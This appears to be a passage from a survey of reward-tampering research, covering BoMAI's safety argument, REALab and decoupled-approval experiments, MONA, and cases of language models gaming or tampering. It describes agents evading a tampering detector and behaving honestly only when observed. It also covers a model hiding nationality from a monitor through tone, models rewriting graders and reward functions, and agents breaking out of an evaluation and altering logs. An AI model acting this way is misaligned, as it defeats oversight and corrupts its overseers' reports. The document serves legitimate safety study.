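To make the memory-cell model less probable, Cohen and colleagues change the type of program that can serve as a world-model. Each program runs on a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. This machine has five tapes:

- The *action tape* contains BoMAI's actions.
- The *noise tape* contains random bits, for events that depend on chance.
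- The *output tape* receives the predicted observations and rewards.
- The *short work tape* has a fixed number of cells, ℓ.
- The *long work tape* has no limit.

During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes predictions, but it can't move along the long work tape, so it has to calculate with the ℓ cells of the short one. Between episodes, it can use both work tapes but can't write predictions.

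Limiting memory only during episodes suits an accurate model of the real room. If the operator goes home and talks to colleagues, this model can compute the consequences between episodes, when its memory is unlimited. During an episode, it only has to track the room and can treat the outside world as frozen. The memory-cell model has to compute what would happen outside before it can output the reward, so that computation must fit on the short tape.

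The prior then penalises longer tapes by multiplying a model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each additional cell. If β is 1/2 and the memory-cell model needs 20 more cells, the penalty makes it about a million times less likely at the start. If β is 1/10, the factor is 10^20.

The 2019 version left open how the prior depends on the rest of the program. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states, because a machine can use these as memory too. Doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell, so a machine with S states has a memory requirement of

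Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

and its prior probability is proportional to

β^Space / (S² · N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. A machine with 1,024 states therefore counts as having ten extra cells. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, as the performance theorems require.

### The proof of eventual safety

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its predicted rewards match some feature of the real world that actions in the current episode can't affect through the outside world. The match must hold for every possible sequence of actions, including those BoMAI never takes. The number the operator types is such a feature, unlike the number the cell holds later. A model that matches no recognisable feature also counts as non-benign.

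The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory within an episode than the true model μ (the *Space Requirements Assumption*). A model counts as accurate here if it predicts everything that will happen under BoMAI's actual policy almost exactly.

The first step is to show that if β is small enough, models that need more memory than μ are unlikely ever to become the most probable. Cohen and colleagues combine all these models into one weighted average, ρ, and divide the probability that ρ gives the observed history by the probability that μ gives it. This ratio starts at 1, and if μ is true, its expected value never rises above 1. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most one in 1,000. If β is so small that the prior probability of μ is more than 1,000 times that of ρ, the chance that a model that needs more memory than μ ever becomes the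 most probable is also at most one in 1,000.

The rest of the proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the chosen model is accurate from some episode onwards.
2. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, the chosen model needs no more memory than μ from some episode onwards.
3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, every accurate non-benign model needs more memory than μ.

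Once both of the episodes in the first two points have passed, the chosen model can't be non-benign. This is the Eventual Benignity Theorem:

lim_{β→0} P(there is an episode after which the chosen model is always benign) = 1.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. It doesn't specify which value of β to use, because this depends on how much memory the unknown true model requires. Choosing a very small value to be safe lowers the prior probability of the true model if simpler models need less memory, and this weakens the bound on how often BoMAI needs its mentor.

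### Evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption

Cohen and colleagues examined whether larger environments require models with more memory, using ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they chose the smallest neural network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median on the public leaderboard. They measured memory by the width of the network's largest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables in its state.

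Width tended to increase with the number of variables. The smallest network was 8 units wide for balancing a pendulum, a task with three variables, and 400 units wide for a two-legged walking robot, a task with 24.

This is a weak test. A harder version of the walking task has the same 24 variables, but its network was 1,600 units wide, so a task's difficulty can matter as much as its size. The agents were also designed to get high scores rather than to use the narrowest network that would work. At least five of the ten used methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn how good actions are or which ones to take, without learning a model that predicts the environment.

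The assumption also concerns a much more specific comparison, between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world around it. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing environments where one contains the other, but they found no existing data of this kind. They present the test mainly to show that researchers can study the assumption empirically, and do not claim to have settled it.

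David Krueger, commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, questioned the intuition behind the assumption. He was discussing a version that penalised computing time instead of memory, but his point applies to both. An operator deciding on a reward may think about what will happen after leaving the room. Even a benign model may need to simulate these thoughts to predict the reward, and a memory-cell model could reuse that work to predict the outside world. Cohen replied that the operator does not imagine every outside event that matters for accurate prediction, so the memory-cell model would still have some extra work to do. The difference between the models is therefore smaller than it would be if the benign model could simply treat the outside world as frozen.

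### Other misleading world-models

The memory cell is only one way for a non-benign model to fit the data. Wei Dai received the largest prize in the discussion, $120, for a stranger example. A short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might discover that somebody uses their output to predict an operator's behaviour. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on their predictions, then change them to manipulate its actions.

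Cohen answered that a program calculating the same predictions directly would run faster, and the prior at that time favoured fast programs. Dai objected that the direct program might be much longer, because it would have to contain all the methods that the inhabitants could discover for themselves. Paul Christiano added that a program could largely avoid the time penalty by calculating its predictions in advance and storing them in a table.

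Cohen has since replaced that prior with the memory penalty, which would heavily penalise a large table if the program needed it during an episode. But the program can still work between episodes without penalty, so a simulated civilisation could do much of its thinking then. The Space Requirements Assumption rules out such a program if it is accurate and non-benign. The intuition behind the assumption gives little reason to expect that to hold, because the program does not need to simulate our outside world during the episode.

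Another commenter described a model that predicts rewards correctly for the mentor's actions and for the actions it steers BoMAI towards, but falsely predicts a reward of 0 for all others. BoMAI would never try those other actions, so it would never discover the error. Cohen answered that if the model selects actions for their effects on the outside world, it has to calculate those effects and the penalty applies, and that if it selects them in some other way, it is benign.

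### Safety only in the limit

Christiano argued that the theorem needs none of this machinery. To act on the memory-cell hypothesis, BoMAI has to take an action for which the two models predict different rewards. If the reward matches the operator's number, the memory-cell model loses probability. BoMAI can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times under almost any prior.

This argument shows that eventual safety means little by itself, since any one of those mistakes could be a disaster. Cohen agreed that trial and error would lead to the same limit, but said the penalty was meant to make BoMAI safe without trial and error. Christiano was not convinced that the penalty did this, because many hypotheses resemble the memory-cell one. Dai asked how many episodes BoMAI would need to become safe, but neither version of the paper gives a bound on that number.

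The proof indicates that the danger comes before BoMAI has learned enough, when its chosen model may be both inaccurate and non-benign. A small β can exclude models with large memory requirements from the start, but the Space Requirements Assumption applies only to accurate models.

Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason to expect safety even during this period. BoMAI should soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. That is enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world pointless, and BoMAI should take much longer to learn how to make such plans because it never observes that world directly. This is plausible for a model that treats reward as final when the operator types it. But the memory-cell model also fits the demonstrations, because it too can predict that opening the door early leads to zeros, unless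 something outside later changes them.

### The operator

Even with a perfectly benign model, BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator. Dai pointed out that BoMAI would manipulate the operator if this were the best way to get a high reward. He put the probability of this at more than 90% if the episodes and answers were long enough. He was less worried about hypnosis than about a persuasive world view that made the operator feel generous towards BoMAI. The operator might then leave the room and spread that view.

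Cohen accepted that the result does not protect the operator's mind, but argued that such manipulation is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. BoMAI would choose its words only for their effect on the reward, and very harmful side effects on the world seldom arise unless something selects for them. If an operator came out hypnotised, the designers could change the set-up, for example by having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation.

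Dai replied that if the designers block each form of manipulation they discover and run the system again, they give it more chances to find one that does lasting damage. Stopping after the first failure would be safer but would make a useful answer less likely. Who is right depends on how often words chosen to win over one person would also do great harm outside the box, and neither side had evidence about that.

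A smaller problem is that BoMAI receives a reward of 0 after the door opens, which gives it an incentive to keep the operator in the room. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the correct answer is "yes", BoMAI has a reason to answer "no", because a worried operator would leave. Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward for the episode at any time, which would partly remove this incentive.

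Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than ordinary deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works if the operator recognises the threat, but it offers less protection if BoMAI has already persuaded them to do something that seems harmless.

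### Leaks

The causal argument fails if information can leave during an episode, because BoMAI could then act on the outside world while it still had rewards to collect. Cohen and colleagues therefore sketch a room that they believe a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage to block radio waves. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and types by blocking laser beams.

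If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's. The hardest leak to prevent is sound travelling through the solid support for the glass box, so they propose to dampen it and mask the rest with random noise. They also consider whether an operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person stops only one neutrino every few years.

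One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that any such room could hold a superintelligent system, which might understand physics better than its builders. The commenter thought the real protection was that manipulating the operator would be easier than escaping. On this view, an operator who was harder to manipulate would make the system more dangerous, because escaping would become the easier way to get reward.

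Cohen rejected this account. He wrote that if the room leaks, the set-up is not safe, even with an easy source of reward inside. On this view, the design's safety depends on a claim about physics as well as on the theorems. Cohen thought other channels were very unlikely and proposed shutting BoMAI down or changing the room if anyone discovered one.

### Cost and usefulness

Nobody can run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a vast number of alternatives, and compare all possible plans for an episode. Christiano noted that with two choices per step, an episode of n steps requires about 2^n evaluations. He doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of 2^n people, who could do the same search by hand or find a better method. Cohen replied that a practical version would use a more efficient search, but that designers would have to check whether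 each shortcut preserved the safety argument. The paper compares BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that preceded the chess and Go program AlphaZero.

Christiano mainly objected that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good. People who relied on it could fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter expected owners to remove the restrictions for the same reason. Cohen replied to this commenter that owners who believed the safety measures prevented human extinction would probably keep them, and that BoMAI doesn't add to the existing pressure to take risks.

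Cohen and colleagues suggest questioning the agent repeatedly to get better answers. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the box, and ask again with a better understanding of why it failed. In another episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Dai pointed out that BoMAI would also optimise this argument to sound convincing, so the researcher would need a counter-argument, then a reply to that, and so on, in a tree of arguments that grows exponentially. Testing proposals outside avoids some of this, but only when the tests are quick and harmless.

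The discussion also raised a problem that the safety theorem does not cover. The commenter cousin_it asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen answered that BoMAI would not avoid them and that someone would have to add this feature.

### Two variants

The variants in the journal version are meant to produce correct answers rather than convincing ones. The first adapts *AI safety via debate*, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue about a yes-or-no question. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, which receives the reward. The hope is that a false argument will rarely survive an intelligent opponent. But either system could also win by gaining power in the outside world and interfering with the decision. Cohen and colleagues therefore put both systems and the judge in the sealed room and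 make both systems lose if the door opens early.

A weakness in this variant had already come up in the forum discussion. A losing debater can claim that its opponent is trying to manipulate the judge and that reading on is dangerous. Cohen suggested that the judge could then stop reading the accused debater's messages and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai replied that this would reward real manipulation, because a debater who was caught would still win 75% of the time. They agreed that the scheme depends on whether exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out, which neither knew how to test safely.

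The second variant replaces reward with a test of how well BoMAI informs the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability for it. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of this probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus the probability if it does not. If the event happens, BoMAI scores about −0.11 when the operator entered 90%, −0.69 for 50%, and −2.30 for 10%. Misleading the operator about the event therefore usually lowers the score.

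BoMAI has to choose its words before anyone knows the outcome, so it predicts the outcome from a log of earlier events. The designers have it treat future entries in this log as independent of its actions, so it expects no gain from making an event happen. It would still need the sealed room, because otherwise it could raise its score by replacing the operator with someone better at prediction.

A rough early version in the forum discussion had another problem. If the test questions covered every subject, the system might respond to a question about curing cancer by saying that the operator had more to learn about economics. Cohen suggested choosing test questions related to the operator's question. The score would then encourage BoMAI to answer that question, but only to the extent that the chosen predictions captured what the operator wanted to know.

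## Tests in trained agents

The theorems above mostly describe agents that plan or learn perfectly. A trained agent may never discover that it can tamper, and its training may not maximise reward as a causal diagram assumes. From 2020, researchers built simulated environments in which agents could interfere with their own feedback, and tested which training methods led them to tamper.

### A reward that the agent can pick up

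An ordinary simulator sends the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, a 3D simulation platform, Kumar and colleagues replaced this channel with a physical object in the world, called a *register*. The usual register is a pair of blocks whose value is the distance between them along one axis. At each step, a program writes the correct reward by positioning one block, and the agent then reads whatever distance it finds.

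If the first block, the base, stands at 0 and the correct reward is 1, the program puts the second block at 1 and the agent reads 1. If the agent moves the base to −20, it reads 21, because the program still measures from the base's original position and puts the second block at 1. Moving the base corrupts every later reading, while moving the second block affects only the next one.

An experimenter can measure corruption by comparing the value the program wrote with the value the agent read. A difference doesn't prove that the agent had a motive to tamper, since it may have bumped into a block by accident. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent with a baseline agent.

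In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

An agent that learned from rewards in the usual way ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around. A second agent learned by imitating demonstrations that reached it through a register. It collected apples and left the registers alone, although in theory it could have made the demonstrations easier to imitate by fixing the register at a constant value. A third agent received a score for the long-term value of each action and maximised that score one step at a time. It collected apples until its route took it up to a register, which it then picked up.

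### Decoupled approval

The third agent's behaviour suggests a remedy, which Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and co-workers tested in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They used *approval* as feedback, meaning that a supervisor scores each action with its long-term consequences already taken into account. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, so it has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later. But an ordinary approval agent still receives an inflated score for an action that immediately corrupts the register.

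A decoupled agent samples two actions independently from its own policy. It takes the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. Its update rule is

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, α is the step size and d̃ is the approval that the agent observes for k. The rule makes k more likely when its approval is high. It is the standard *policy gradient* rule with k in place of a.

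The guarantee requires corruption to be *additive and query-independent*. This means that the observed approval is δ(s, k) + c(s′), where δ is the supervisor's real approval and c(s′) is an error that depends on the state s′ to which the agent's action has led. The error can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked. The average update is then

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

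The first term is the update that an agent with uncorrupted feedback would make. The second term splits into a product because a and k are independent. Its last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The corruption therefore cancels on average but still adds noise to individual updates.

Suppose a robot can clean the floor, with an approval of 1, or jam its sensor, with an approval of 0. Jamming adds 10 to whatever the sensor reports next, and the robot currently does each half the time. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after cleaning and 10 after jamming, so it learns to jam. A decoupled agent has just jammed the sensor half the time, whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to both readings on average. It therefore reads an average of 6 when it asks about cleaning and 5 when it asks about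 jamming. The difference is 1, the same as with a working sensor, so the agent learns to clean.

The cancellation fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. If jamming added 10 only to the score for jamming, the robot would read 5 on average for jamming and 1 for cleaning, and would learn to jam. If it jammed only 5% of the time to begin with, the averages would be 0.5 and 1, and it would learn to clean. They suspect that some guarantee still holds when such actions are rare enough, but have not proved this. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and it does not strictly hold even in REALab.

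They also adapted Q-learning to estimate the approval of each action. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, and it can converge on tampering unless the algorithm corrects for this. They proved that, with the correction, the differences between the agent's estimates approach the real differences in approval, at least when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action.

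### Results against standard agents

For the apple task, the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It did not specifically penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages after long training, about 100 million steps for most agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
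|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward learner with a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

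The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate.

Most of the improvement over the standard learner came with the switch to one-step approval. In the policy-gradient version, approval alone cut tampering from 78% to 18%, and adding decoupling reduced it to 6%. The approval agents also had much more help than the standard learner, because their supervisor already knew how to do the task, so comparing approval with decoupled approval is a better test of decoupling. The difference in tampering between those two was clearly larger than the variation between training runs, which was under 3 percentage points, but there were only two runs per agent.

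How much decoupling matters depends on the task. An approval agent tampers only when its normal route passes an opportunity to tamper, so one-step approval may be enough if the feedback equipment is far from that route. But if a single action, such as an instruction to another program, can start a long sequence of events, every opportunity may be one step away.

The detector was a network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. When it assigned a high probability to tampering, it ended the episode and imposed a penalty. It caught every episode in which a standard agent that had not trained against it tampered. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. A detector's accuracy on existing agents is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on agents that gain by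 avoiding it.

In a real application, people would have to give accurate approval feedback on actions the agent does not take, which is harder than judging an outcome they can see. The experiments also used far more feedback than people could provide.

### Which algorithms anticipate outside changes

The agents above differ in the feedback they receive. The learning algorithm matters too, even when the reward is the same. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions do not always take effect, for example because a supervisor stops them or a motor is damaged. They added a function to the MDP that converts the agent's policy into the actions it really carries out, and compared four algorithms:

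- **Q-learning** values an action by its reward plus the value of the *best* action in the next state. It uses that value even if a supervisor always blocks the best action.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent's policy *would* choose.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent *really* carries out, including any override.
- **Evolution strategies** try out variants of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, whatever the reason for it.

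Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for one that affects its current action. Evolution strategies can learn to avoid both kinds of intervention.

They illustrated this with an agent that chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and gets the other option 10% of the time. In the simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and cheating earns 1. In reality, honesty earns 2 and cheating earns 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent. If it cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The last column follows from these rules.

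| Algorithm | Preferred option | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that was honest in both places and preferred reality would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only when observed, a deception that nobody programmed. Each algorithm learned the same policy in each of its 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are probably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward function is faulty.

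Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, as two further grid worlds show. In one, an agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise sometimes stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating the random moves as part of the environment, that is, by telling the algorithm which action it chose instead of which one it carried out.

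These results come from small problems and long training, but they undermine the assumption that reinforcement learning always produces a reward maximiser. Whether an agent has a motive to avoid interference depends partly on its update rule, which a designer might choose for unrelated reasons, such as speed.

### When a short horizon does not stay short

BoMAI's safety argument relies on an agent that cares only about the current episode. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether setting an agent's horizon to a single step really makes it short-sighted. Their agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

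| Previous move | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that cares only about its present reward should always defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation therefore suggests that the agent has learned to give up present reward for future reward.

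A simple policy-gradient learner with a one-step horizon almost always passed the test by defecting. Later runs added population-based training, a common technique that trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward and each agent's own horizon stayed the same, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

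One reason is that the outer process compares agents after several steps, when cooperation has had time to produce a benefit. But cooperation appeared even when the process replaced agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit when agents are compared.

The same correlation can mislead a single agent. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a one-step horizon and no outer process settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent tended to repeat its previous action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It could therefore fail to learn that defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

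As a remedy, the researchers moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that the next agent to arrive benefited from each act of cooperation. This *context swapping* reduced cooperation almost to its original level, although it stayed as high as 20% with some small populations. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also shifted users' interests faster and further. By design, recommendations in the simulation always changed users to some extent, and the effect of this training appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%.

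The people running an episodic agent like BoMAI can undo its short horizon without changing its reward. If they trained several versions and kept whichever earned the most over many episodes, they could select for one that used early episodes to earn more in later ones.

### MONA

*MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two were language-model tasks, in which both methods received the same rewards.

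In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. A grader rewards correct tests, whether or not they are thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code earns 1 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary learning credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.9 either way, so easy tests have no advantage.

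Over ten training runs for each method, the ordinary model learned to write trivial tests and earned a high observed reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less observed reward but wrote better code. Because the tests help determine the reward, the ordinary model's behaviour comes close to reward function tampering, although writing tests was part of its job.

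The second setting is closer to gaming. A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and it almost never triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance, but not the MONA model's.

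The third setting is input tampering in a small grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can instead block the camera with one box and push both in for a double reward. A MONA agent didn't learn to do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the horizons at which blocking the camera earns more reward.

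The way approval is determined can also bring back multi-step cheating. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten text. The model in training soon learned to convey the nationality to that copy through its tone. Approval therefore has to be based on a prediction of whether an action will help, not on what happens after it. An overseer can still misjudge a single action, and MONA leaves the agent with a motive to mislead that overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

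MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct their cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the original work by testing MONA with a trained model as the overseer. Heath confirmed the original contrast from the published data for a neural-network agent. An agent trained with ordinary learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The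 best of the resulting agents never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. It had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat, so the lack of cheating is little evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

### Language models that tamper or game during training

The grid worlds from the earlier research can also test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of these worlds into text and kept a hidden score for the intended reward. They first tested four models from 2025 without further training.

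In one task, an agent should water tomatoes but can also make dry ones look watered, which is input tampering. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4. In a boat race, the model stepped back and forth over one rewarding tile instead of completing laps, which is gaming. The prompts did not explain the goals, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. When another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. Misunderstanding can also make a model appear safe. A related model did well on a test of whether it would let itself be interrupted, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

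Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the observed reward. The training widened the gap between observed and hidden scores because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and stopped exploring before they found the safe one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, had the same problem.

Other studies have produced reward function tampering directly. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasing opportunities for gaming. The models learned mostly gaming in training, but some rewrote their own reward function when tested on a task they had not trained on. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that this happened in less than 1% of cases and that the sequence of training tasks was artificial. But further training against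 gaming and harmful behaviour did not eliminate the tampering.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the tampering happened during training. The researchers gave a model permission to change the program that graded its code, and it learned to replace the real checks with ones that any answer would pass. They chose this set-up because it makes the behaviour easy to study, and they note that developers of ordinary coding systems can simply withhold the permission.

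### Cheating in evaluations

The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the incident involved about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to alter logs during the process.

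METR inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 agents took part in the attack itself. The evidence has limits, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

Presenting a false solution to an unchanged scoring program is gaming, whereas altering records that a score depends on would be input tampering. The formal definitions do not quite fit either act, because they concern the reward that an agent's training maximises, and an evaluation score need not affect training. The agents pursued the score anyway, plausibly because they had learned to do so earlier. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, likewise writes that models often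 learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not they have done the task.

Cheating is common in evaluations, but its frequency varies widely between models. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

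These figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models but cheated 11% of the time, and the next best model cheated 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan (2026) also does not measure reward tampering separately, since it counts any exploitation of weaknesses in a goal or its evaluation, including ordinary gaming.

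Even the lowest rate is not negligible for an agent in constant use. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in ordinary work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, and had 100 opportunities a day, it would cheat five or six times a week.

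## From a tampering incentive to intervention against humans

A reward maximiser that gains by tampering need not harm anyone, since it could jam its sensor and then do nothing else. The BoMAI papers open with a brief claim that a capable one would also remove the people who might interfere. In 2022, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, joined by Michael Osborne of Oxford, turned that claim into an argument with explicit assumptions.

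### Takeover in the BoMAI papers

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described a general recipe for using reinforcement learning. The designers construct a signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that maximises it, and make sure doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. The last step fails if the agent can take over the world. It could neutralise every intelligent threat to its position, meaning people, and then collect the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. Cohen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

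The journal version by Cohen and colleagues adds that careful design would not help, because an agent with enough power can override any procedure for giving it reward. A list of programs that exploited their objectives could wrongly suggest that a more careful designer can close every loophole.

Both passages describe what an agent would gain if it managed to take over, and they credit the idea to earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Except in the case of AIXI, which starts with every computable hypothesis and so already has the true one, they do not explain how an agent would come to see its reward as something it could seize. They mention the danger mainly to motivate a design that avoids it.

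### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, address this missing step. They start with an example that assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The intended reward is the number on the box, and the observed reward is the number the program reads.

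These numbers have always been equal, so two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. In the *distal* model, or box model, reward is the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, or camera model, it is the number the camera records. Other models place reward even closer to the agent's computation, as the signal in a wire behind the camera or the content of a memory cell.

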